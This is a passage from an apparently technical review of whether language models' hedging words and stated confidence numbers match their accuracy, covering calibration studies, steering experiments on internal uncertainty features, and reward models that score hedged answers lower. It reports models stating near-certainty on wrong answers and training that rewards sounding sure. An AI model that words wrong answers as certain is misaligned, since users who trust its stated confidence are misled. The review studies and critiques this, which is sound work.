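| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.148 | 0.028 | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.241 | 0.082 | 0.651 | 0.632 |

AUC here is the accuracy of the model's most confident answers, averaged over every possible cutoff, so it also depends on how easy the questions are. It is a different metric from AUROC. The team defines ECE with squared gaps, so the ECE values are hard to compare with those of other studies.

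The fitted values matched accuracy much better, cutting the ECE by about two thirds on TruthfulQA and by four fifths on SciQ. But the AUC fell slightly on all three sets, so the phrases were no better at picking out wrong answers.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, models available in 2023 were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% when they expressed uncertainty. Guessing would have scored 25%. Readers would expect an answer that comes with "I'm certain" to be right far more than 53% of the time.

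Zhou and colleagues also tested how overstated certainty affects people. Groups of 25 played 50 rounds of a trivia game, deciding in each round whether to rely on an AI's answer or look up the answer themselves. In one version, the AI sounded certain of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. These players scored lower than those whose AI used its words accurately, even after the errors stopped.

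#### Newer results

*Don't Pick a Winner* (October 2026) reports the accuracy of two models on claims marked "as far as I know". The 95% intervals here are calculated from its figures.

| Words in the answer | Qwen: answers | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: answers | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 80% (77–83%) | 1,025 | 71% (68–74%) |
| No hedge | 1,758 | 59% (56–61%) | 712 | 61% (57–65%) |
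| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 42% (33–51%) | 484 | 51% (47–56%) |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28% (20–38%) | 237 | 30% (25–36%) |

For both models, answers with more confident hedges are more accurate, and the most and least confident groups differ in accuracy by at least 40 points. But the words overstate accuracy. In the pooled surveys, people read "confident" as 0.90, "likely" as 0.655 and "possibly" as 0.38, and each group's accuracy is 8 to 24 points below the value for its word.

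Despite the large differences between groups, the words separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well overall. Ranking unhedged answers just below "I am confident", as in the table, gives an AUROC of about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama. Qwen writes no hedge in 67% of its answers, so its words can't separate right from wrong among those.

Worded confidence can still outperform stated numbers and token probability. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on a set of hard exam questions and had Llama 4 Maverick rate how sure each answer sounded. On average, this rating was roughly 10% better than either alternative on both calibration (ECE) and separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC). The two measures were nearly uncorrelated across models, so how well calibrated a model's words were gave almost no indication of how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

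Some of that AUROC probably has little to do with probability words. Small models often ignored the instructions and left out any sign of uncertainty. The rater tended to score these answers as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the rater raised the AUROC by detecting answers that didn't follow the instructions.

### Errors without a hedge

Most answers that users see contain no hedge, so the accuracy of a model's hedges matters less than how many of its errors are hedged. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) measured this with two Gemma models, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super and Qwen3-Next-80B. Each model answered 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. For instance, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

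Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% vs. 40.2%), but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. That share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

The published figures imply about 1,170 attempted answers, of which about 520 were wrong and 200 were hedged. Discarding every hedged answer would remove about 130 errors and 70 correct answers, leaving 390 errors and lowering the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

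A signal with just two values, hedged and unhedged, has a simple AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{h_{\text{wrong}} - h_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

where $h_{\text{wrong}}$ and $h_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that have a hedge. With 24.7% and 11.1%, this gives 0.57, close to the 0.56 that the study reports for its three levels of certainty. Even if the models had never hedged a correct answer, the AUROC would have been only 0.62. Hedging more of the wrong answers would help more than removing every unnecessary hedge.

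The models showed the same weakness on incomplete questions. They asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of them and guessed the missing detail on the rest. Their error rate rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0%, but they hedged their wrong answers about as often as before (27.3% compared with 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned an assumption or the missing context.

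The 75.3% probably overstates the problem a little, given the study's narrow definition of a hedge and its request for concise answers.

*MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI physics and GE scanner operation, found even less separation. In 5,460 free-text answers from four models, hedging predicted each model's errors no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50). Together, these results suggest that how well unprompted hedges predict errors varies a lot with the model and the subject.

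### The same word on seven tests

If 70% of a model's "likely" answers are correct on one set of questions, a user would like to assume that about 70% will be correct on the next. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption with seven models and seven question sets covering general facts, common sense, maths, medicine, law and mixed exams. They prompted the models to include exactly one confidence marker in each answer, and grouped answers without a marker separately.

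Liu and colleagues calculated each word's accuracy on the training part of a question set, which had about 2,000 to 20,000 questions. They then used this accuracy as the confidence for every answer with that word in the test part of the same set or another. For comparison, they also asked the models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Liu and Cohan later ran a similar test using internal confidence instead of accuracy.

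In the table, each spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. "Order" is the rank correlation between the words' accuracies on pairs of sets. "Link to accuracy" is the correlation between a word's accuracy on a set and the model's overall accuracy on that set.

| Model | ECE, same set | ECE, other set | ECE, stated number | Spread of one word across sets | Spread of words within a set | Order | Link to accuracy |
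|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
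| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

A word's accuracy carried over well to new questions from the same set, with an average ECE of 0.08. On a different set, the ECE rose to 0.18. The ranking of words by accuracy also changed between sets. The rank correlation was 0.21, so a word near the top on one set was only slightly more likely than chance to be near the top on another.

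Accuracy depended more on the question set than on the word. A typical word's accuracy varied by 23% of its mean across sets, while accuracy varied by 20% between words within one set. With the stricter minimum of 100 uses per word, the variation between words falls to 12%, but the variation across sets stays at about 24%. These two figures don't cover exactly the same words, but the difference is large. For most models, a word's accuracy also closely followed the model's overall accuracy on the set.

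Larger models did better. Across the seven models, those with higher overall accuracy tended to have less variation in a word's accuracy between sets (a correlation of −0.88) and a more stable order (0.75). Seven models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

Three of the paper's comparisons are weaker than they look. Words had a lower ECE than stated numbers on the same set in every model except GPT-4o, but the words' values had been fitted to the training questions, while the numbers were used as stated. Fitting the numbers in the same way would have lowered their ECE too. A model can also get a low ECE within one set by giving every answer the same value, as in the earlier example of a model that always gave 59%.

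Liu and colleagues also criticize the models because only four of the 49 combinations of model and question set included a word with an accuracy below 10%. But three of the seven sets consist of yes/no questions, on which a model that used a word only when it was guessing would still be right half the time. An accuracy near zero isn't a reasonable target for those sets.

Finally, they argue that differences in difficulty change the order of the words, citing an easy and a hard set of maths problems. The rank correlations between these sets were 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. These are low, but higher than the same models' averages across all pairs of sets (0.12 and 0.11). Keeping the subject the same seems to have raised the correlations more than the difference in difficulty lowered them.

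### What it means when "fairly certain" shifts

Liu and colleagues use "fairly certain" as their example of a word whose accuracy they calculate for each set. Suppose a model uses only two expressions and takes two tests, one easy and one hard. The numbers are invented:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 55% |
| "Fairly certain" (60% of answers) | 90% | 65% |
| "Possible" (40% of answers) | 77.5% | 40% |

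On each test, answers the model gives with more confident words are right more often. But answers it calls "fairly certain" are right 90% of the time on the easy test and 65% on the hard one, and answers it calls "possible" on the easy test are right more often than "fairly certain" answers on the hard one. The words therefore show how reliable an answer is compared with others on the same test, but not its chance of being right.

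A calibrated model would instead change how often it used each expression. If "fairly certain" always meant 90% and "possible" always meant 40%, the model would have to use "fairly certain" for 90% of its answers on the easy test and only 30% on the hard one, which would require detecting that the second test was harder. For the models Liu and colleagues tested, the accuracy of answers given with a particular expression was strongly linked to the model's overall accuracy, which suggests that the models mostly didn't adjust their wording enough.

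The test format can also change a word's accuracy. A blind guess is right half the time on a yes/no question but a quarter of the time on a question with four options. If the model uses a word to mark guesses, answers with that word will therefore be right more often on yes/no questions, even if the model uses the word the same way in both formats.

### Fitting a value to each word

Where a model's words are consistent but overstated, researchers can measure what each word is worth for that model. The method in Duan and colleagues, which they call VOCAL, does this by choosing values that best predict which answers are right. An answer's confidence $c_y$ is the average value of the probability words in it. VOCAL looks for the values that minimize

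$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[z\log c_y + (1-z)\log(1-c_y)\big] \;+\; \gamma\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(c_i - c_j)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part penalizes confident wrong answers and doubtful right ones. If a word always appears alone, and *k* of its *n* answers are right, this part is smallest when *k*/*c* = (*n* − *k*)/(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = *k*/*n*. In other words, the fitted value is simply the word's accuracy. For "possible" in the invented data, it would be 14/40 = 0.35. The method adds something new only when answers contain several words.

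The second part smooths the values by pulling two words' values together if their similarity $W_{ij}$ is high, so that data on common words can inform the value of a rare one. The strength γ was 0.005. Similarity was the share of three-unit sequences that two phrases have in common. If those units are letters, "likely" and "unlikely" have a similarity of 0.67, while "likely" and "probable" have a similarity of 0, so the smoothing could pull opposites together but not synonyms.

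#### The fitted values

For each question set, the team fitted the values to 300 answers and tested them on 1,000 others. The table compares some of the published values with those from the pooled human surveys. A dash means the published table has no value for the phrase.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, science | GPT-3.5 Turbo, science | GPT-3.5 Turbo, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.677 | 0.880 | – |
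| "Very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 | – | – |
| "Likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 | – | 0.997 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.908 |
| "Possible" | 0.464 | – | – | – |

Duan and colleagues write that models often use "possible" with much less doubt than people do, but the word isn't in any of their tables of fitted values. For "very likely", GPT-4o's value is less than half the human one. They conclude that tables based on human readings don't apply directly to models.

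That may be true, but many of the fitted values are too unstable to describe how a model uses a word. "Likely" is 0 in one column and almost 1 in another. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's medical answers, "highly likely" is 0.008 and "most likely" is 1.000, so the smoothing did little to bring related phrases together. With 300 answers and dozens of phrases, many phrases probably appear only a few times. A word that appears once, in a wrong answer, gets a value close to 0.

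GPT-4o's value for "very likely", 0.355, is also doubtful. Seven other phrases in the same table, including "because" and "can", have exactly the same value. Every value in the table is a multiple of 1/31, which is consistent with averaging 31 rounds of fitting that each ended at 0 or 1. The safest reading is that GPT-4o was right less often with "very likely" than people would expect, by an unknown amount.

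#### Performance against other methods

Fitted values separated right from wrong answers better than values assigned by people. The biggest improvement was for GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the AUROC rose from 0.41 to about 0.60. An AUROC below 0.5 means the answers that sounded surer to people were more often wrong. Fitting can correct this error because it can change how the probability words rank as well as their values.

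The team also compared VOCAL with two methods that use the token probabilities of a single answer. The table gives the better of these two methods in each case.

| Questions | Model | VOCAL | Best token-probability method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.573 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.645 | 0.627 |
| SciQ | GPT-4o | 0.700 | 0.663 |
| SciQ | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.717 | 0.568 |
| GSM-Hard (harder maths) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.715 | 0.567 |
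| GSM-Hard (harder maths) | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.679 | 0.580 |

VOCAL performed about as well as methods that sample five answers and compare them. It had the highest AUROC for Qwen2.5 72B on SciQ, but several sampling methods beat it on TriviaQA. It needs only one answer per question once the values exist, so it takes far less compute to run.

The comparison favours VOCAL because it learned from 300 answers already marked right or wrong, and the other methods did not. The comparison is also uneven because the methods scored different answers to the same questions. VOCAL's prompt told the model to include uncertainty phrases in its answer, while the other methods used an ordinary reasoning prompt.

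Even at VOCAL's best AUROC, 0.717, many wrong answers are worded more confidently than right ones. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.1 was "not completely confident" that looking into sunlight can trigger a sneeze, although its answer was right and five sampled answers all agreed. In another, it was "fairly confident" of a wrong medical diagnosis, although its sampled answers disagreed.

Raising the number of training answers from 100 to 500 increased the AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.60. Values fitted to one model also worked fairly well for others on the same science questions, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72. But Duan and colleagues fitted separate values for different question sets, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that this was necessary. Building a reliable table for a general-purpose chatbot would require hundreds of marked answers in each subject.

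## Finding why words and numbers disagree

Suppose again that a model writes "It is likely Naypyidaw" and then states 95%. That figure may simply be common in the text the model learned from, or later training may have rewarded high numbers. The model may write 95 or 100 after nearly every answer. Or the network may hold one signal for how sure to sound and another for how likely the answer is to be right. Each explanation predicts something different:

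| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies phrasing from its training text | It favours words and percentages that are common in that text, whatever the question, and does so before any later training | Correlations only |
| Training rewarded sounding sure | Hedges get rarer and numbers get higher between earlier and later versions of the same model | Controlled tests of the scoring programs used in training, and comparisons between model versions |
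| The number scale is stuck at its top | Nearly all numbers are the same, and changes that affect the words leave the numbers alone | Clear as a description, uncertain as a cause |
| Separate internal signals | Altering one signal inside the network changes how sure the model sounds, and a different signal predicts whether the answer is right | Interventions in small models for the first half, correlations for the second |

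One cause can also produce another. For example, if training rewards high numbers, it could cause the model's numbers to stick at the top of the scale.

### The same stories in three formats

The box puzzles at the start of this report come from an August 2026 experiment in which Mazzaccara and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the same 450 logic stories in three formats. In one story, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and the model has to work out whether it is in the yellow one. The answer is certain if the story rules out both the white and black cases, but open if it rules out only the black one. Only this premise differs, so the right level of confidence follows from logic and doesn't depend on the model's factual knowledge. The answer was certain in 150 stories and open in the other 300.

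- **Words.** The prompt began the answer ("The stamp") and the model continued it, typically with "is" or "might be". Claude Haiku, another language model, judged whether the result sounded certain.
- **Abstention.** The prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if the story didn't settle the question.
- **Score.** The model gave its confidence from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). Only a 5 counted as certain.

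The model consistently sounded certain when the answer was certain. The table shows how often it also sounded certain about the open stories, and how many of those errors the team could correct by changing the network's activations.

| Format | Sounded certain about open stories | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

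The 14% leaves out 61 answers that only listed the possible places or repeated the facts. Counting these as suitably cautious would lower the figure to 11%.

#### Twenty features for doubt

To make the repairs, Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, extra networks that imitate a layer's computation with many units, few of them active at once. These units, called features, are usually easier to interpret than the layer's own activations. The team looked for features that were more active in open stories than in settled ones and that also made "might" or "could" more likely as the next word. They kept the 20 that best met both criteria and changed their strength while the model wrote.

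With the 20 features switched off, the model stopped expressing doubt in all 206 open stories it had answered correctly. With the features at half strength, it still expressed doubt in 39% of them. Switching off the 20 strongest features for certainty had no effect on the settled stories, and weakening randomly chosen features had no effect on either kind. The model seems to write "is" by default, using features that are active in both kinds of story, and to write "might" only when a small group of features is strong enough to override this. In the stories where it wrongly wrote "is", fewer than half of the features specific to uncertainty were active.

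Strengthening the 20 features to 1.5 times their normal activation fixed 23 of the 34 wording errors, and 2.5 times fixed 32. At three times, the model switched to "I don't know" in 30 of its 82 abstention errors. Strengthening the features also raised accuracy on open stories from 64% to 71% in Chinese and from 44% to 57% in Italian, so they don't just stand for particular English words.

#### Why the score didn't move

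The same change repaired only 1 of the 241 errors in the scores. Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute this to saturation, because in these errors the model gave the token "5" an average probability of 0.95, which left little room for the features to change the outcome.

A rough calculation suggests that saturation isn't the whole explanation. The strength of a push on a probability *p* is easiest to measure as a change in its log-odds:

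$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the wording errors, strengthening the features raised the probability of an uncertain word from 0.11 to 0.95, an increase of about 5 in log-odds. An equal change against the "5" would have lowered its probability from 0.95 to about 0.11, and most scores would have changed. These figures are averages, so the result is approximate, but the features evidently affected the score much less than the words.

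This could mean that the score depends on other parts of the network, but a weaker effect on other tokens is also unsurprising because the team selected the features for their effect on "might" and "could". A fairer test would select features by their effect on the score and check whether they also change the wording.

The cutoff was lenient, since any score below 5 counted as uncertain, and a stricter one could only have raised the 80% error rate. But the prompt asked how confident the model was in the answer to a yes/no question without having it write an answer first, so a model that was sure the puzzle had no definite answer could reasonably have given a 5. Only the score format has this ambiguity, which may account for some of the difference between the formats.

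The experiment also tested only one model, which has 4 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Larger models and models that reason may behave differently, and results from stories with a logical solution are weak evidence about questions of fact.

### A direction for sounding unsure

The stories show that a few features can control how unsure a model sounds. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had already found something similar in three other models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). They asked the models trivia questions and had a larger model rate how much doubt each answer expressed, counting refusals such as "I don't know" as doubt.

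For each model, they took the average activations for the questions with the most doubtful answers and subtracted the average for those with the least doubtful answers, much as Kumaran later did. The activations came from the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. The difference is a direction in activation space. Directions from different question sets were very similar in the middle and later layers. Adding the direction to the activations made the answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound less doubtful. A direction taken from one question set also worked on the other two. These interventions are evidence that the direction controls expressed doubt.

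Ji and colleagues then compared the expressed doubt with semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. If the wording reflected this variation, the two would rise and fall together. The table gives their correlation and, in brackets, the share of questions the model refused to answer. It also includes the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
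| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 (5%) | 0.38 (9%) | 0.05 (43%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 (2%) | 0.24 (6%) | 0.15 (15%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 (4%) | 0.31 (8%) | 0.08 (37%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 (1%) | 0.49 (4%) | 0.59 (14%) |

The correlations are moderate at best for the three smaller models, and close to zero for some of them on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Refusals probably explain part of this, since the two lowest correlations come from the two models that refused most often. A model that replies "I don't know" every time expresses a lot of doubt, but its answers don't vary, so it counts as a mismatch even when refusing is sensible. Ji and colleagues treat these cases as a side effect of the measure.

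The direction may separate refusing from answering at least as much as it separates "might" from "is", because before steering, the models rarely expressed doubt without refusing. In Qwen3-4B, the features that controlled "might" also controlled some refusals, which suggests that hedging and refusing are related but not identical.

#### Predicting false answers

False answers often had high semantic entropy but expressed little doubt, so this mismatch should help detect them. Ji and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that used semantic entropy, expressed doubt or both to predict whether an answer was false. The AUROC, averaged over the three smaller models and three question sets, was 0.67 for either signal alone and 0.72 for both together.

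Adding expressed doubt to semantic entropy helped in all nine pairs of model and dataset, but the gain varied widely. It was 0.005 for Llama on TriviaQA and 0.22 for Qwen on PopQA, where expressed doubt alone did just as well as the two measures together. Some of the gain probably comes from refusals. The test counted them as not false, so a high doubt score identifies many replies that aren't false just by recognising "I don't know".

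Llama's false answers were also partly predictable before it began to answer. Classifiers that read both signals from the activations at the end of the question, without any sampled answers, predicted them with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.75.

### Separate signals for confidence and accuracy

Ji and colleagues studied wording, and several 2026 studies have looked for a similar separation between the numbers a model states and its likelihood of being right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure its accuracy on that question. In a separate prompt, the model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it.

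They then trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the activations. In the base version of Qwen, one probe's readings had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's accuracy, even though its prompt didn't mention confidence. Another probe predicted the confidence number the model stated well. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

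The weights of two probes can be at right angles even when the signals they read are related. If the activations consisted of two numbers that always rose and fell together, and each probe read one of them, the probes would point at right angles but their readings would be perfectly correlated. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. To rule out a hidden overlap, Miao and Ungar compared groups of ten directions for each signal and found them about as far apart as random groups. This strengthens the geometric result, but the correlation between the two readings across questions would be the most relevant figure.

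The relationship also depends on the prompt and the method. Miao and Ungar calculated directions by subtracting average activations, as Ji and colleagues had. The cosine similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, which means the direction for high confidence pointed partly away from the direction for right answers. Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning interfering with the rating. But the prompt printed in their paper asks for the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so the request itself may change the relationship.

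#### Changing the stated number

Miao and Ungar added the confidence direction to the activations at different strengths. In the base version of Llama, the average stated confidence on maths problems ranged from 18% to 86%, compared with 45% without steering. The direction also shifted stated confidence on other subjects, and directions from base models shifted it in the instruction-tuned versions, so later training hadn't removed this signal. The size of the shifts is less certain than whether confidence rose or fell. Llama's average on TriviaQA without steering should be the same in every test, but Miao and Ungar report 48% in one and 24% in another.

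The intervention shows that the direction controls the number. It doesn't show that the number and the accuracy are independent, because the model only rated its confidence and didn't solve the problems. When Miao and Ungar steered the model while it did both, its accuracy fell as the steering got stronger. A probe that predicts accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses this information.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of two 3-billion-parameter models produce high confidence numbers. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one, and asked for its confidence. For cases where the model had been confident in its wrong answer but much less confident in the correct one, they compared the activations before and after the swap.

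A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the high confidence. Qwen2.5 3B has 527,743 possible connections between its components. On one question set, removing the 3,000 most important connections eliminated 79% of the network's preference for high numbers over low ones. Eight of the ten most important components on that set were also in the top ten on each of the other two. The parts of the network that retrieve facts were largely in earlier layers, and the confidence components responded to an answer mostly regardless of whether it was right. The result is strong for the cases tested, but the team selected cases in which a wrong answer had raised confidence, so the components may matter less elsewhere.

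Kumaran and colleagues, who had traced Gemma 3 27B's confidence reports to activations right after the answer, couldn't change the reports by altering activations at the last token before the answer, where the model generates the answer's first token. The reports therefore seem to depend more on a judgement about the finished answer than on the process that generated it, which also fits with their coming from a separate signal.

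#### A lost signal or a wrong scale

Comparing a probe with the model's stated numbers can show which kind of mismatch a model has. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its numbers had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe of its last layer, read at the end of the answer, scored 0.81, so the network contained information about correctness that its stated numbers barely reflected.

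A model trained for forecasting shows a milder fault. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that the model's stated probabilities and a probe ranked its forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76. But the stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe, and forecasts at 93% came true only 70% of the time. Rescaling could fix this, because the stated probabilities contain the same information on the wrong scale. On questions from another news source, however, their AUROC fell to 0.59. Probes are also trained on answers already marked right or wrong, which helps their calibration, while a model's stated probabilities get no such correction.

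#### Words against numbers

These interventions show that there is a signal for sounding sure in wording and in stated numbers, but most of them target only one of the two, so they don't show whether both come from the same signal. Ji and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, as did Miao and Ungar, so a researcher could measure the angle between their two directions, or add one direction and check whether it also changes the other output. The three-format stories come closest to such a test, and there the features for wording barely changed the score. Kumaran's finding that phrases and numbers contributed different information about a model's later choices also suggests separate signals, though it rests on correlations.

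### Phrasing from the training text

Imitation is an older explanation. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added phrases to trivia questions, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and let GPT-3 complete the answer. Accuracy across four question sets averaged 40% after phrases of certainty and 47% after phrases of doubt. They then looked for an explanation in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and counted phrases in its section from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange:

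| Phrases | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People write "I'm sure it's a simple error" when asking for help and "I think this should work" when giving it. A model that imitates this text would associate words of certainty with people who don't know the answer. Similarly, in a sample of 100 uses of "100%", only 3 expressed complete certainty, and 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure". The most frequent percentages included 50%, 95% and 100%.

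The peaks at 95% and 100% resemble the saturated scores that Cacioli found in small models. But if the models were just copying common percentages, they should also produce 50% often, and they rarely do. Copying may explain why the models produce round numbers and 95, but something else must favour the high ones.

The study also measured how phrases in the prompt affect the answer, not which phrases a model chooses for its own answers. Ulmer and colleagues found that models tend to use markers that are common in ordinary text, which is closer to that question but is also only a correlation. The direct test would be to train two models on texts that differ only in their phrases of confidence.

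In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace a model's stated number to individual training texts. They used OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each answer, they retrieved ten training texts resembling the question and answer, and ten resembling the request for a confidence score. They estimated each text's influence by comparing how training on it would change the model's parameters with how training on the model's own reply would change them. Then they compared every text in one group with every text in the other.

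Texts about the subject were more influential in 59% of the pairs for OLMo2 7B, 54% for the older OLMo 7B and 44% for OLMo2 13B (calculated from the published ratios). Xia and colleagues conclude that the 13B model may be imitating expressions of certainty without relating them to the question.

The evidence is weak because the percentages aren't far from 50% and the texts came from a keyword search, which missed any that made the same point in different words. The estimates also hardly changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the method measures influence on the whole conversation and has little to do with the number.

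### Training that rewards sounding sure

After learning from text, most chat models are trained further with a reward model, a program that scores their answers by predicting human preferences. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested one of these programs. On average, it gave plain statements a score of 4.03, statements with words of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. They also found a bias against hedges in the human preference data, but none in favour of words of certainty. Such rewards would teach a model to drop its hedges more than to write "certainly", which fits the large share of plain sentences in the models' answers.

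More recent work suggests that the bias persists. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models' accuracy at recognising correct answers dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested numeric confidence by attaching a high or low confidence score to the same response. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the high score, whether the response was good or bad.

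These tests change one thing and hold the rest constant, so they show what reward models prefer, but not whether that preference causes the mismatch in the finished model. Training on this preference would make both words and numbers more confident, and would cause a mismatch only if it affected one more than the other. That is possible, because a model can leave out a hedge but has to write some number when asked for one.

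Comparing a model before and after the training gets closer to an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback used more words of certainty than of doubt, while their predecessors did the opposite. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows that preference training also removed hedges and disclaimers from Tulu 3 70B's answers to safety questions. Instruction-tuned models also state higher numeric confidence, as described earlier, which fits the same pattern.

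Such comparisons don't rule out other explanations, because the training changes more than the model's way of speaking. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed one family of models through each stage of training and found that the token probabilities became more concentrated at every stage. A model that states higher numbers after training may therefore be partly reporting a real rise in its internal confidence. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the average, spread and saturation of models' scores explain many differences between base and instruction-tuned models better than the type of model does. Training could produce those scores, but two models with the same kind of training can still differ in how strongly their scores cluster at the top. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with a reward that penalises doubt and once with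 one that doesn't, and compare its words and numbers for the same answers.

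## Bringing words and numbers into line

Ways to fix a mismatch differ in how much access to the model they need and which signals they align. Anyone can change a prompt or rewrite an answer afterwards, but training requires the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

| Remedy | Access needed | Signals it aligns | Questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to hedge | The prompt | Words with sampled agreement | Not needed |
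| Rewriting with a phrase lexicon | The model's answers | Words with accuracy | Needed |
| Training on hedged answers | The weights | Words with sampled agreement | Not needed |
| Training the stated numbers, then rewriting | The weights | Numbers with sampled agreement, then words with numbers | Needed |
| Training on counts of right answers | The weights | Numbers with accuracy | Needed |

Two remedies described earlier also apply here. VOCAL assigns new values to a model's words without changing the model, and strengthening internal features changes the model's activations as it writes.

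### Instructions to hedge

Plain instructions to express uncertainty raise the faithfulness score a little. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues also tested 12 prompts that were more elaborate, including worked examples, personas and promises of a reward for matching words to confidence. They tried these on five models. The best prompt for each model added 0.04 to 0.08 to its score, and no single prompt was best for all five.

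The researchers then tried prompts based on metacognition, the psychologists' term for awareness of one's own thinking. The most successful ones told the model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. Another language model wrote 20 versions of these prompts, and each served as a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every question). The table gives the faithfulness scores on PopQA, the set of obscure facts. Where two figures appear, they come from prompts written by different models.

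| Model | Plain instruction | Hedging examples only | Examples and claim of self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The hedging examples alone account for half to three quarters of the gain, although Liu and colleagues call the claim of self-awareness crucial. People preferred answers from the full prompts to those from the plain instruction 83% of the time.

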